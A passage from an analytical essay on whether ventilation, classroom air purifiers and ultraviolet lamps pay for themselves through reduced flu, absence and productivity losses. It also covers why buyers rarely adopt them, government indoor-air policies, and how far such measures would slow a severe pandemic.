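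The last of these assumptions matters most, and the evidence for it is mostly observational. In one study they cite, respiratory illness was about 50 percent less common in a nursing home building that received twice as much outdoor air as three others on the same site. Buildings can differ in many other ways, so comparing four gives little evidence about the cause. But 50 percent is cautious compared with the Wells-Riley model's predictions. In a classroom of 200 cubic metres with 26 people, the improvement would raise ventilation from about one air change an hour to almost five. The model predicts that this would cut the risk from shared air by about 80 percent, or by two-thirds if settling and natural decay are already equivalent to one air change an hour.

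Hanson and colleagues also use two estimates of cost. For the higher one, they take installation prices from a 2022 industry price book, around £100 per square metre in most types of building, and assume that heating uses 15 percent more energy. For the lower one, they use cheaper installation prices from 2011 and assume 7 percent more energy. Both estimates include maintenance and a replacement system after 30 years.

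At the higher cost, mechanical ventilation has a benefit-cost ratio of 2.7 in "local" buildings (schools, hospitals and community buildings). At the lower cost, the ratio is 6.3 in local buildings, 1.9 in commercial buildings and 1.6 in industrial ones. In homes, the benefits are smaller than the cost in both cases.

### The same calculation without pandemics

These ratios belong to level 2, because nearly two-thirds of the disease cost used to calculate them comes from pandemics. Level 1 counts only the seasonal part. If the benefits of ventilation divide between seasonal and pandemic flu in the same proportions as the costs, seasonal flu accounts for 36 percent of the benefits, or £1.1 billion a year.

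The table applies that percentage to each type of building. Benefits and costs are yearly averages per square metre over 60 years, discounted and in 2020 prices.

| Building type | Benefit, all influenza | Benefit, seasonal flu only | Cost | Ratio, all influenza | Ratio, seasonal flu only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | £10.2 | £3.7 | £1.6 to £3.8 | 2.7 to 6.3 | 1.0 to 2.3 |
| Commercial | £2.3 | £0.8 | £1.2 to £4.0 | 0.6 to 1.9 | 0.2 to 0.7 |
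| Industrial | £0.3 | £0.1 | £0.2 to £1.0 | 0.3 to 1.6 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Residential | £0.3 | £0.1 | £1.1 to £3.8 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 or less |

Only local buildings pass level 1 on flu alone, and at the higher cost they pass only because a ratio of 0.97 is rounded up. Hanson and colleagues assume that half of poorly ventilated buildings already have an adequate system that nobody operates properly. Running those systems as intended is cheaper and has a higher ratio, 5.5 in local buildings or 2.0 without pandemics, though heating the extra outdoor air still costs money.

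Pandemics matter more to the case for ventilating commercial buildings. At the lower cost, ventilation pays for itself if the yearly chance of a severe pandemic is at least 0.4 percent, which is below the lowest figure Hanson and colleagues consider plausible (0.5 percent). At the higher cost, the chance would have to be about 3.4 percent, slightly above their highest figure (3.3 percent). So a funder's decision about offices and shops could depend more on a contractor's quote than on any pandemic forecast.

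The 36 percent split is reliable for the country as a whole, because Hanson and colleagues assume that ventilation works equally well against seasonal and pandemic flu. It is less reliable for each type of building. They note that offices and shops largely closed during Covid-19, while schools, hospitals and homes stayed in use. If their estimate of where people catch flu reflects that pattern, it understates the share of seasonal flu caught in commercial buildings and overstates the share caught in local buildings.

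The seasonal benefit also counts only influenza. If colds, Covid-19 and other winter infections together cost as much as flu, and ventilation prevented them equally well, all the ratios in the last column would double, and commercial buildings would pass at the lower cost. On the cost side, the calculation ignores carbon emissions from extra heating and doesn't distinguish new buildings from old ones that need new ducts.

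The care home trials suggest lower ratios. Hanson and colleagues in effect assume that better ventilation prevents 25 percent (half of half) of the infections people would otherwise catch in a poorly ventilated building. The average reduction in the English and South Australian trials was about 9 percent. If that figure also applied to ventilation, the seasonal ratio for local buildings would fall to between 0.35 and 0.8, so the benefits would be smaller than the costs under either cost estimate unless other diseases made up the difference. With a 22 percent reduction, the optimistic end of the trials' range, the ratios would hardly change. The English filters added perhaps one or two air changes an hour, compared with nearly four in the classroom example, so 9 percent is probably too pessimistic for a full ventilation system, but no randomised trial of this kind has tested one.

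### Gains in productivity

Fresh air may help people work better even when nobody in the building is ill. Hanson and colleagues rely mainly on a 2006 analysis of nine studies, which compared how well people did tasks such as typing, multiplication and proofreading at different ventilation rates. Performance improved as ventilation increased, but each further increase helped less.

None of this evidence covers rates below 6.5 litres per second per person, so Hanson and colleagues extended the trend down to their starting point of 2 litres. That gave an improvement of 2.8 percent. They applied 1.4 percent, the bottom of their range, to wages in commercial and local buildings.

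Even this cautious productivity estimate changes the result for offices, adding £4.2 per square metre a year in commercial buildings and £3.4 in local ones. Including the benefit from preventing seasonal flu brings the totals to £5.0 and £7.1, and the level 1 benefit-cost ratios to 1.3 to 4.2 for commercial buildings and 1.9 to 4.4 for local ones. Productivity makes up more than four-fifths of the commercial benefit, so commercial buildings would still just break even at the higher cost if ventilation prevented no flu. The trials that found no effect on infection therefore barely affect the case for ventilating them.

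The case is weak where it assumes that better performance on short tasks leads to better work over a year. Hanson and colleagues call their productivity figure rough and warn that the studies may apply only to fairly simple office work. The commercial category also includes supermarkets and bars, where staff rarely do tasks such as proof-reading. But the productivity gain needed to break even is small. With the seasonal flu benefit included, it is about 1.1 percent for commercial buildings at the higher cost and 0.1 percent at the lower, which even an employer who doubts the first figure could easily believe.

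### Missed school days in Milan

The benefits of cleaner air are easier to measure in schools than in offices because schools keep attendance records. In Milan, researchers randomly chose 42 of 95 primary school classes to receive an air purifier from November 2023 to June 2024, while the other classes had none. *The Effect of Air Purifiers in Schools* (Bonan, Granella and colleagues, 2025) reported that the purifiers cut absence by 12.5 percent. *Clean Air in Schools* (Brown University Pandemic Center, 2026), a summary of research on the return from better school air, gives the reduction as 1.34 days per pupil a year.

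In a May revision with the same title, Bonan, Granella and colleagues (2026) replaced those numbers with an estimated reduction of 17 percent, or 2.1 days in a 200-day school year.

Each purifier costs €2,000 to buy, and over ten years it needs three new filters at €250 each and about €314 of electricity. In a class of 21.6 pupils, that comes to about €14 per pupil a year. Bonan and colleagues value a missed day at €130, with €73 for healthcare and €57 for childcare. The resulting benefit-cost ratio is 19 if a purifier lasts ten years and 9.5 if it lasts five.

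They call this ratio an upper bound, because the healthcare figure is for influenza, and many of the illnesses that purifiers prevent may be too mild to need a doctor. It is more useful to ask how few missed days a purifier would have to prevent to cover its cost:

| Assumption | Value of a missed day | Days per pupil a year to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the 2026 version, ten-year life | €130 | 0.11 |
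| Value in the 2025 version, ten-year life | €102 | 0.14 |
| Childcare only, ten-year life | €57 | 0.25 |
| Childcare only, five-year life | €57 | 0.50 |

On the first line, a purifier pays for itself if each pupil misses one day less every nine years.

The 2.1-day reduction is much less certain than the costs. In the year before the trial, attendance was already changing differently in the classes that later received purifiers than in the others. Random assignment can easily produce such an imbalance when each school has only two to six classes per grade. Bonan and colleagues corrected for it by fitting a separate straight-line trend to each group. Without the correction, the estimated benefit shrinks to 0.2 percentage points, or about 0.4 days a year, and chance could easily explain it (P = 0.52).

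The correction is reasonable, but the team hadn't planned it before seeing the data. It also assumes that the earlier drift would have continued at the same rate, which nobody can check. A sceptic could fairly prefer the uncorrected result of 0.4 days, which would still be worth about €52 per pupil at €130 a day, well above the €14 cost. But the data are also compatible with no benefit.

### A larger trial in Nebraska

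*The Efficacy of Portable Air Filters in Classrooms on Indoor Air Quality* (Lau, Bovaird and Nosham, 2026) reports a larger trial, funded by the Nebraska legislature, in 317 classrooms of 51 elementary schools over two school years. Most classrooms received a purifier with a HEPA filter, and some of these purifiers also used activated carbon or ultraviolet light. About 15 percent of classrooms received a machine with no filter that only circulated the air. The Milan trial had no such dummy machines, so the Nebraska trial better separates the effect of filtration from the effect of having a new device in the room.

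The filters did not reduce absence through illness over the full year. The detailed results only weakly support the autumn and spring reductions mentioned in the report's abstract. None of the autumn differences between filtered and unfiltered classrooms was statistically significant. A few of the spring differences were, depending on how many days of ventilation data the model averaged. In winter, absence tended to be slightly higher with the filters, but not significantly. With three types of filter, three seasons and eight versions of the model, some differences would reach significance by chance. The team had to leave out about 40 percent of pupils because their records linked them to more than one classroom.

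A separate analysis covered total attendance for 2,604 pupils in the first year. Attendance rose slightly in every group, from 94.9 to 95.2 percent of school days, and the filters made no significant difference. The result for filtered classrooms is equivalent to about 0.4 fewer missed days per pupil in a 180-day year, with an interval from 0.4 more to 1.2 fewer.

That central estimate happens to match the uncorrected one from Milan. The interval excludes Milan's headline figure of 2.1 days, although Milan's air was probably dirtier and its purifiers were different. It includes the 0.11 days needed to break even at Milan's prices. A trial would need more than a hundred times as much data as the Nebraska analysis to detect an effect that small reliably.

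No realistic trial will therefore show that a classroom purifier fails level 1 on attendance. This success is awkward for the no-regret argument, because the measure passes mainly by being cheap, and the evidence cannot distinguish a small benefit from none. A school district that accepts the central estimate should buy purifiers, but one that wants proof of a benefit before buying will probably never get it. At worst, a district that buys them loses about €14 per pupil a year, plus any harm from the noise and draught.

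### Ventilation and attendance in California

Evidence on ventilation and absence comes mainly from observational studies. In a 2013 study, Mendell and colleagues followed 162 classrooms in 28 Californian schools for two school years. According to the Brown University Pandemic Center, raising ventilation from 4 litres per second per person, the state average, to about 7 was associated with 3.4 percent less absence through illness. The change would cost $4 million a year in energy. Schools would receive $33 million more in attendance-based funding, and families would save $80 million on care for sick children.

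Brown's summary gives the $33 million as a figure for all of California in one place and for a single district in another. The statewide figure is much more plausible for such a small change in absence. This funding also shouldn't count as a benefit to society, because the state pays what the schools gain. That leaves $80 million in benefits to families against $4 million in energy costs, a ratio of 20 to 1. The $4 million doesn't include fans, ducts or installation, so this ratio applies only where a school can get more air from the equipment it already has.

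The Californian effect is also far smaller than the one in Britain's national estimate. If absence fell in proportion to the increase in ventilation, the full improvement of 8 litres per second that Hanson and colleagues consider would reduce it by about 9 percent. They infer that respiratory illness would fall by about 30 percent, based on a group of studies that includes the Californian one. The two outcomes differ, because pupils also stay at home with stomach upsets and with colds they caught elsewhere, but the study that measured ordinary classrooms still gives the smallest effect.

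In studies of this kind, pupils' absence can distort the measurement of ventilation. In Nebraska, absence tended to be higher on days when classrooms had more ventilation than their design required, the reverse of what Lau and colleagues expected. The likely reason is that they calculated ventilation from carbon dioxide, which pupils breathe out. When several pupils are at home ill, carbon dioxide falls and the classroom appears better ventilated for those who remain. Each classroom's average should be less affected by this problem, and in winter, classrooms with more ventilation on average did have less absence. But ventilation wasn't randomly assigned, so other differences between classrooms could explain that too.

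### Test scores

The largest claimed benefits of cleaner school air are in learning. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, the gas company put air filters in every school within five miles. Michael Gilraine compared these schools with others outside that radius. According to the Brown summary, the filters raised mathematics scores by 0.20 standard deviations and English scores by 0.19, at a cost of about $1,000 per classroom a year. Researchers had found no gas pollutants inside the schools, so the filters presumably worked by removing ordinary pollution.

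According to the summary, filters are about 210 times as cost-effective as smaller classes, which would require an extra teacher for every two classrooms to have the same effect. That ratio seems too high even on the summary's own figures. Spread over two classrooms of about 31 pupils each, a $75,000 teacher costs about $1,200 per pupil, compared with $33 for filters. Filters would then be about 37 times as cost-effective, which is still a very large advantage if the effect is real.

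Only 18 schools received the filters, all in one area after an unusual event. Randomised trials have since given much weaker results. In the Nebraska trial, which tested the idea directly, reading and mathematics scores rose 0.12 and 0.11 standard deviations less in classrooms with filters. The difference was statistically significant, but it disappeared when Lau and colleagues used the broader achievement levels that the state also reports. These results don't justify concluding that filters harm learning, but they are hard to reconcile with a gain of 0.20 standard deviations.

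Trials elsewhere point to small or short-lived effects. Bonan and colleagues describe a trial in Bogotá that raised scores by 0.03 standard deviations within four months but had no effect the next year. In Lahore, where the air is far dirtier, an early gain of 0.15 standard deviations had disappeared after a long holiday. Gignac (2021) reports that removing 89 percent of fine particles from the air of high school classrooms in Barcelona for an hour and a half did not improve pupils' attention.

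In one double-blind trial, which the Brown summary also covers, 162 college students in Tianjin scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in English when purifiers cut fine particles from about 40 to 13 micrograms per cubic metre. Pollution at the higher level may well impair people during an exam. An ordinary British or American classroom has less pollution to remove, so a funder there shouldn't include test scores in the level 1 calculation. Brown's researchers also warn that studies finding no effect are less likely to be published.

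### Paying for itself without stopping pathogens

A purifier can reduce absence without preventing infections. Fine particles from traffic and heating irritate the airways, so a child with asthma or a persistent cough may miss fewer days in cleaner air. The results from Milan fit this explanation at least as well as they fit fewer infections. The purifiers supplied only about one air change an hour. In winter, when flu is most common, their estimated effect was about half as large as in the rest of the year and was not statistically significant. Bonan and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Pupils may catch many winter infections through close contact, which filters do little to prevent, or outdoor pollution may be so bad in winter that classrooms remain unhealthy even with a purifier.

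This leaves a gap in the usual no-regret argument. A machine can work against any airborne pathogen and also repay its cost, but for unrelated reasons. If most of the ordinary benefit comes from less pollution or less stuffiness, the machine is still a no-regret purchase, because it meets level 1 whatever the source of the benefit. But that benefit isn't evidence that the machine would slow an epidemic. That claim needs separate evidence, and the best available comes from the trials that found no clear effect.

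The Brown summary reports that removing mould from schools in Texas cost about $500,000 per project and was associated with gains of 0.15 standard deviations in mathematics. If the gains are real, removing mould may be a good investment, but it does nothing to reduce the spread of airborne viruses between pupils.

The benefits also depend on the type of equipment. Filters remove pollution and pathogens but not carbon dioxide. Ventilation removes carbon dioxide, but it can bring in polluted air beside a busy road. Ultraviolet light reduces neither pollution nor stuffiness, so it can pay for itself only by preventing infections.

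Buyers who care mainly about pollution may also choose different settings from buyers who care about disease. In Milan the purifiers cut fine particles by 41 percent outside school hours but by only 18 percent during them, when pupils and teachers stirred up dust and opened windows. The daily average of 33 percent therefore partly reflects cleaner air in empty rooms. A school concerned with pollution could reasonably let its purifier slow down whenever a sensor detects few particles. On a clear spring day, the purifier would then run slowly even if a pupil in the class were infectious. Running it faster would cost little more, but the school would have to justify that cost by the infections prevented, because the benefit to attendance from less pollution would be too small.

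A treatment that costs very little can look worthwhile even when a trial finds no significant benefit. In an American trial with 236 pupils who had asthma, classroom HEPA filters did not significantly reduce symptoms. According to the Brown summary, the results of a later economic analysis were still favourable because the filters cost only $4.94 per pupil. If a year of life in full health is valued at $50,000, a figure often used in the United States, less than an hour of extra full health per pupil would justify that cost. Almost any small difference in favour of the filters would meet that threshold, even if it arose by chance.

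### Which buildings and equipment pass

The table gives the author's judgement of each case at level 1. "Null trials" means the care home trials.

| Building and equipment | Source of most of the ordinary benefit | Level 1 | Effect of the null trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools, portable purifiers | Fewer missed days | Probably passes, but unproven | Small, because the benefit may come from less pollution |
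| Schools and hospitals, running existing ventilation properly | Less flu, some productivity | Probably passes | Moderate: flu alone may no longer cover the cost |
| Schools and hospitals, new mechanical ventilation | Less flu, some productivity | Close to break-even on flu, better with productivity | Moderate, as above |
| Offices, new mechanical ventilation | Productivity | Passes if the productivity gain is real | Very small |
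| Care homes, quiet portable filters | Fewer infections | Unproven | Large |
| Any building, ultraviolet light | Fewer infections | Unproven | Large |
| Homes and factories, new mechanical ventilation | Less flu | Fails on average | Makes a failure worse |

Each row averages over spaces that differ a great deal. Hanson and colleagues point out that crowded parts of a factory, such as changing rooms, may justify ventilation that the factory floor does not. For most homes and factories, they suggest cheaper steps, such as opening windows.

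Care homes are the hardest case, because residents gain the most from each infection avoided but the evidence that filters prevent infections is weakest there. A rough calculation values each avoided infection at £800, before any hospital bills. Hanson and colleagues value a year in full health at £60,000, which makes avoiding ten days of ordinary flu symptoms worth about £330. The projection for Australian aged care by two of the South Australian researchers implies about one death per 256 infections. If each frail resident who dies loses two years of life, deaths add about £470 per infection.

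The central estimate from the English trial is 0.08 fewer infections per resident each winter, which would be worth about £66. A care home could justify spending that much per resident each year on filters, upkeep and electricity. But the trial's results are consistent with anything from a benefit of about £300 to a harm of nearly the same size. A care home also can't count better attendance as a benefit, as a school could, and few residents earn wages that cleaner air might raise.

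The case for ultraviolet light depends even more on preventing infections, since the lamps do not make a room fresher for staff or residents. If the Melbourne trial finds that its lamps cut Covid-19 by a quarter, the case for them at level 1 would be much stronger. A null result would leave them with almost no demonstrated benefit in years without a pandemic, but would hardly change the case for a classroom purifier.

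## Why are measures that appear to pay for themselves not already in place?

A classroom air purifier costs about €14 per pupil a year and probably returns more than that, yet schools seem slow to buy them. More than half of American schools have no plan for managing their indoor air, according to the American Lung Association (2026). This is surprising because employers and building owners look for ways to save money, and air filters have been on sale for decades. If cleaner air returned more than it cost, some of them should have bought filters and gained an advantage over their competitors. Either the returns are smaller than advocates claim, or something prevents the buyer from getting the benefit.

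The larger a measure's claimed return, the harder it is to explain why so few people have adopted it. *Indoor Air Quality Matters*, an article from the American economic think tank CEPR, repeats Joseph Allen's estimate that every $40 spent on ventilation per worker brings the employer $6,000 to $7,000 in productivity. By that estimate, a firm with 100 workers would spend $4,000 a year and gain at least $600,000. Firms do overlook savings, but it seems unlikely that most would overlook one that large every year.

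Some published claims are plainly too high. The Brown University Pandemic Center's *State Guide for Clean Indoor Air* (2025) claims that cleaner air can help pupils "stay in school for 13% more days". Pupils in the Nebraska trial already attended about 95 percent of days, so a 13 percent increase was impossible. The figure probably comes from the first version of the Milan trial, which reported about a 13 percent fall in absence, not a rise in attendance.

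### Who pays and who gains

A developer who builds an office to sell pays for its ventilation, but the people who later work there get the benefit. Economists call this a split incentive. The Royal Academy of Engineering calls for regulation partly because of this problem. Peter Guthrie, who chaired its working group, said that developers "will not directly benefit" from designing buildings for health. Similarly, a landlord gets no return on better filters unless the tenant pays more rent, and a tenant with three years left on a lease has little reason to install ducts that last thirty years. MassLandlords' *The Air We Breathe*, an article for Massachusetts landlords, adds that it is not clear where a landlord's responsibility for indoor air begins and ends.

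A split incentive is at most part of the explanation, because developers provide lifts and large windows, which also benefit tenants. They do so because tenants can see these features and will pay for them. Clean air is invisible, so two offices can look identical at a viewing even if one has five times the other's supply. If buyers offer the same price for both, the developer who spent more does not recover the extra cost.

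Sensors could help with this. *Advancing Healthy Indoor Air* (Ananthasekar, Hartke and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boston put 4,400 of them in more than 120 public schools and shows the readings on a public website. But filters and ultraviolet lamps don't lower carbon dioxide, the usual measure of ventilation, so a tenant who judged an office by it would not see their benefit.

An employer that owns its building and measures its air may still have too little reason to act, because infections spread beyond the office. Suppose filters cost £100 for each infection they prevent at work, and each of those infections would cost the employer £80 in sick leave. The employer would lose £20 for each infection prevented. But a worker who stays well also doesn't infect a partner or child at home. If each infection prevented at work prevents one more elsewhere that would also have cost £80, the filters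 save society £160 for every £100 spent.

In schools, most of the savings go to someone other than the school. The Milan researchers counted only healthcare and childcare costs when they valued a missed day, so none of the savings they counted would go to the school that bought the purifier. Schools also have other uses for the money, such as repairing leaking roofs. Energy is already the second-largest cost for American schools, according to the American Lung Association, and Ananthasekar and colleagues put the yearly shortfall in spending on school buildings at nearly $90 billion.

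California is a partial test of this explanation because the state funds its schools according to attendance. Better ventilation would bring in extra funding worth about eight times the cost of the energy, according to the estimate for that state, but schools had not made the change. Managers may not have known about the effect, there may have been costs besides energy, or the estimate may be wrong.

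The US federal government owns many of its offices and pays the sick leave of the people who work in them. Yet most federal buildings don't meet the ventilation standards that already apply to them, according to the Brown University Pandemic Center's *Cleaner Indoor Air*. This may be partly because of a split incentive within the government, since the agency that runs a building often isn't the one that employs the people in it, but neglected maintenance is at least as likely a cause.

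### Costs that the estimates leave out

Buyers may also know about drawbacks and expenses that analysts have missed. Air filters make noise and draughts, and staff have to clean them, order parts and deal with complaints. Bringing in more outdoor air requires more heating. If a teacher switches off a purifier because nobody can hear the lesson, the school still spends nearly as much on it, but the class gets no benefit.

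These costs would probably have to be large to outweigh the benefit of the purifiers in Milan. A purifier costs about €300 per class a year. If a caretaker spends ten minutes a week on it for 35 weeks, at €30 an hour, that adds €175 and brings the total to about €22 per pupil. The benefit was €52 per pupil by the trial's smaller, uncorrected estimate, which is still more than twice the cost.

The hidden costs would have to reach about €820 per class a year to cancel that benefit. Caretaking is unlikely to cost that much, but the harm from noise could be worth that much. €820 is less than 20 cents per pupil per day for a class of about 22 over 200 school days. If a fan makes lessons slightly harder to follow, the loss could easily be worth more than that, and a cost-benefit analysis that counts only equipment and electricity would omit it.

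### The energy efficiency gap

Economists have argued for decades about a similar puzzle, called the energy efficiency gap. Engineers regularly forecast that insulation, better furnaces and other improvements would save households more than they cost, but many households don't buy them. The usual explanations are poor information, difficulty in borrowing, split incentives and inattention. *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) tested a simpler explanation, that the forecasts were too high.

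The Weatherization Assistance Program makes the homes of low-income American families more energy-efficient, free of charge. It pays only for work that an engineering model predicts will save more than it costs, so every improvement had passed something like a level 1 test based on predicted savings. Researchers randomly chose roughly a quarter of about 30,000 eligible households in Michigan, encouraged them to apply and helped them with the forms. They then compared energy use between these households and the rest to estimate how much the work actually saved in the homes that joined because of the encouragement.

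| Per household | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved a year (million British thermal units) | 56 | 17 |
| Money saved a year | $653 | $232 |
| Savings over the life of the work, discounted | $9,810 | $2,349 |
| Yearly return over 16 years | About 12% | −2.3% |

The work cost an average of $4,585. The forecast savings were about twice that, but households got back only about half of it. Under every combination of lifespan and discount rate that Fowlie and colleagues tried, the savings were between 31 and 76 percent of the cost. The researchers also measured indoor temperatures and found no significant increase, so families hadn't just used the savings to keep their homes warmer. The programme's costs still exceeded its benefits when the value of cleaner outdoor air and lower carbon emissions was included.

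Chicago Policy Review's *Beyond the Rebound Effect* (2020) reports the researchers' opinion that the forecasts were so inaccurate because nobody penalised the engineers when savings fell short, so the engineers did not correct their models against results.

The study covers one programme in one state, and it leaves out some comforts, such as fewer draughts at a given temperature. But Fowlie and colleagues also cite a study of another residential programme in which households achieved only 29 percent of the predicted gas savings. They conclude that, at least for improvements to existing homes, there may be little gap to explain.

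Their participation figures, however, suggest that people can leave a real benefit unclaimed. The team's contractor made almost 7,000 home visits and more than 32,000 phone calls, at a cost of over $1,000 for each additional home the programme improved, but participation rose only from less than 1 percent to about 6 percent. These households would have paid nothing, so even $232 a year was a gain. Some may never have heard about the offer properly. Others presumably disliked the paperwork, didn't want builders in the house or didn't believe the promise. Low sales are therefore weak evidence about what something is worth.

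Forecasts of the benefits of cleaner air deserve less trust than measurements. If the British forecasts for office ventilation were as wrong as the energy forecasts in Michigan, the benefit-cost ratio would fall from between 1.3 and 4.2 to between about 0.4 and 1.3. There is no particular reason to expect an error of the same size, but the British forecasts also combine price lists with effects that nobody has measured in the buildings concerned. The estimates for classroom purifiers are imprecise, but they come from measured attendance in working schools, so they already reflect open windows and purifiers that somebody turned off.

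### What governments have done

In 2021 the White House proposed an American Pandemic Preparedness Plan with $3.1 billion for better protective equipment and building improvements, without dividing the sum between them. Congress did not fund it. Even if all the money had gone to schools, it would have upgraded only about a fifth of the country's 2.5 million public school classrooms, at roughly $6,000 each.

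Since then, most American efforts have relied on persuasion. Brown University's Pandemic Center started its Clean Indoor Air Initiative in 2024. Its proposals include tax credits, help for states that adopt the latest building codes, checks on federal buildings and voluntary guidelines based on pollutants that are easy to measure. The newest step for schools is a website of guidance and tools, which Building Design+Construction's *USGC's Center for Green Schools launches resource on indoor air quality* (2026) reported in November.

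In Britain, the Royal Academy of Engineering called for ventilation tests when builders hand over a building, public ratings like those for food, and regulations by 2030 covering a building's whole life. British progress since then has mostly been in schools. The government distributed about 300,000 carbon dioxide monitors between 2021 and 2023. Its February 2026 guidance describes ventilation as good below 800 parts per million of carbon dioxide and poor above 1,500. London is spending £2.7 million on HEPA filters for at least 200 schools.

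Some other governments have gone further. The table uses Ananthasekar and colleagues' account of the position in July 2026.

| Place | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Carbon dioxide monitoring and a public label in about two million indoor spaces, with reference levels of 900 and 1,200 parts per million | Voluntary until the end of 2026, gradually compulsory from 1 January 2027 |
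| European Union | National standards for indoor environments, and air monitoring in new zero-emission buildings other than homes | Due in national law by May 2026, but some countries are late |
| South Korea | Pollutant limits, monitoring and inspections, with fines or up to a year in prison | In force, last updated in 2024 |
| Taiwan | Pollutant limits, inspections and public disclosure, with continuous monitoring in priority buildings | In force since 2012 |
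| United Arab Emirates | American ventilation standards in government buildings, including one for infectious aerosols | Being introduced |

Except for the infectious aerosol standard from ASHRAE, an engineering society, these rules are mainly about pollutants and stale air. They may still reduce infection by making owners ventilate. But an owner can't meet a carbon dioxide limit by installing a filter or an ultraviolet lamp, so the limit favours ventilation over defences that might be cheaper in the same room.

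The European rules also deal with a conflict between clean air and energy saving. Sealing gaps, one of the most common improvements in Michigan, saves heat by keeping outdoor air out. European governments must now consider indoor conditions when they set energy requirements, so that efficient buildings don't end up badly ventilated.

Indoor air policies protect schools the least. The International WELL Building Institute's *As World Leaders Gather at the United Nations, the Brown Pandemic Center* (2026) announced a database of 253 policies in 53 countries. About 64 percent are legally binding, but only 25 policies cover education, and fewer than half of those are binding. Only eight countries have a government body clearly in charge of indoor air. In the others, an education ministry may have to pay for filters that save the health ministry money.

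Australia may be next to act, though none of the proposals there is law yet. *From Best Practice to Policy* (Noonan, 2026) reports that a New South Wales parliamentary committee has made 38 recommendations, including enforceable standards and a lead minister. Noonan represented the International WELL Building Institute at the inquiry and urged the committee to use the Institute's own certification thresholds, so Noonan's enthusiasm is partly commercial. The Australian Academy of Science, which does not sell such certification, also recommends enforceable standards in its *Submission*.

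### Worth having, even if nobody buys it

The objection is strongest where the buyer would receive the benefit. A firm that occupies its own office pays for the ventilation and keeps any gain in productivity, so neither a split incentive nor other people's infections can explain why it doesn't buy more. It may not know about the gain, but the fact that firms have not rushed to ventilate their offices is still a reason to doubt the productivity estimates, on which the case for offices mostly depends. The objection is much weaker for schools, because families and health services receive most of the benefit. A school could decline to buy a purifier even if everybody agreed on its value.

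A measure can therefore pass level 1 for society and still be a bad purchase for each person who could buy it. Such a measure needs public money or rules, and the right policy depends on what is stopping people. Labels and sensors help if buyers can't judge air quality, and building codes help if developers pay while tenants gain. If the benefit goes to strangers, a government can subsidise the equipment or require it. But if hidden costs are what stops people, a legal requirement would force them to buy something that isn't worth having. A sensible first step would be to pay for purifiers in a few hundred ordinary classrooms and record noise, upkeep, hours of use and attendance.

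Public money and rules also need political support, which a good benefit-cost ratio seldom creates by itself. Rachel Hodgdon, who leads the International WELL Building Institute, complained at a United Nations event that health had been "important, but rarely urgent" (Coco, 2026, *At UN Event, IWBI President and CEO Calls for Health-First Schools*). Health becomes urgent in a pandemic. Governments enacted 42 percent of the policies in the new database in 2020 or later, an acceleration the Institute attributes to Covid-19.

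Advocates now present clean air as a security measure too. The Institute and its partners call it a biosecurity priority for schools, and Brown's researchers mention military readiness. Fear of AI-enabled pandemics could likewise help win political support. A minister who worries about engineered viruses might approve a school filter programme that the education department had requested for years to reduce absence. The economic case for the filters would not require an estimate of AI uplift, even if the minister's support depended on one.

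Fear is an unreliable basis for a long programme, though. Congress declined to fund the 2021 plan while Covid-19 was still spreading. Officials worried about an attack may also protect military bases rather than primary schools, or buy equipment that stays in a warehouse until an emergency and prevents no colds in the meantime. A programme that voters accepted because of AI could lose its budget when a new study made AI look less dangerous, even if its filters were preventing as many missed school days as before.

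## Would the protection that ordinary disease justifies be enough in a severe pandemic?

Ordinary disease justifies only a limited amount of protection. A school has reason to buy purifiers until the next one would prevent too few missed days to justify its price, and to run them at a speed teachers can tolerate. A severe pandemic might require much more clean air, and in different places. Schools, hospitals and perhaps offices pass at level 1 of the three-level test. Homes fail on average, even though families share air there for many hours a day.

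### The same filters against two diseases

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. An outbreak grows while R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Cleaner air lowers R in proportion to the transmission it prevents:

R after = R before × (1 − s × e × c)

- s is the share of transmission that happens in the targeted kinds of building.
- e is the reduction in transmission that the equipment achieves in those buildings.
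- c is the share of those buildings that have the equipment.

Suppose that half of all transmission happens in schools, offices and other shared buildings, and that half of those buildings install equipment that cuts transmission inside them by 66 percent, as in the classroom example where six air changes an hour replaced two. Then s × e × c is 0.5 × 0.66 × 0.5, or 0.165, and R falls by 16.5 percent for any airborne disease.

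In a simple epidemic model, the share of people eventually infected, z, satisfies z = 1 − exp(−Rz). This assumes everyone starts out susceptible, people mix at random and nobody changes their behaviour. The table compares a seasonal flu with an R of 1.3 and a pandemic with an R of 3.

| Equipment | Flu: R | Flu: share infected | Pandemic: R | Pandemic: share infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 42% | 3.0 | 94% |
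| In half of the targeted buildings | 1.09 | 15% | 2.5 | 89% |
| In all of them | 0.87 | Outbreak dies out | 2.0 | 80% |
| In all of them, and perfectly effective | 0.65 | Outbreak dies out | 1.5 | 58% |

Equipping half the buildings prevents almost two-thirds of the flu infections but only about 5 percent of the pandemic ones. A pupil who avoids the pandemic virus at school will probably catch it somewhere else, because so many people have it. Flu with an R of 1.3 is already close to dying out, so a small reduction in transmission breaks many chains of infection.

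The flu result is very sensitive to these illustrative inputs. If flu had an R of 1.2, the same equipment would almost stop it. With an R of 1.5, the share infected would fall only from 58 to 37 percent. With weaker equipment, for which e is 0.2, near the optimistic end of the care home trials, the share infected would fall only from 42 to 35 percent for flu and from 94 to 93 percent for the pandemic.

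To make an outbreak shrink, a country has to prevent more than 1 − 1/R of transmission, which is 23 percent for this flu and 67 percent for this pandemic. If only half of transmission happens in the targeted buildings, equipment installed there cannot prevent 67 percent of it. Air cleaning alone could make the pandemic shrink only if it covered nearly everywhere people infect each other, including homes.

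### What larger models find

Detailed simulations give similar results. MRC-IDE's *Blueprint final report*, by epidemiologists at Imperial College London, describes helios, a model that simulates people moving between homes, schools, workplaces and leisure venues. The researchers added far-UVC lamps everywhere except homes and compared a flu-like virus with a more contagious, Covid-like one. The Covid-like virus has an R of 2.5, and the flu-like virus has an R of about 1.5, judging by the outbreak it causes without lamps.

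When lamps covered a random tenth of the floor area and prevented 60 percent of transmission there, the flu-like epidemic infected 57.9 percent of people instead of 61.2 percent, and the Covid-like one infected 88.5 percent instead of 89.6 percent. The formula above gives about 58 and 88 percent when s is 0.6, a value chosen to fit these results.

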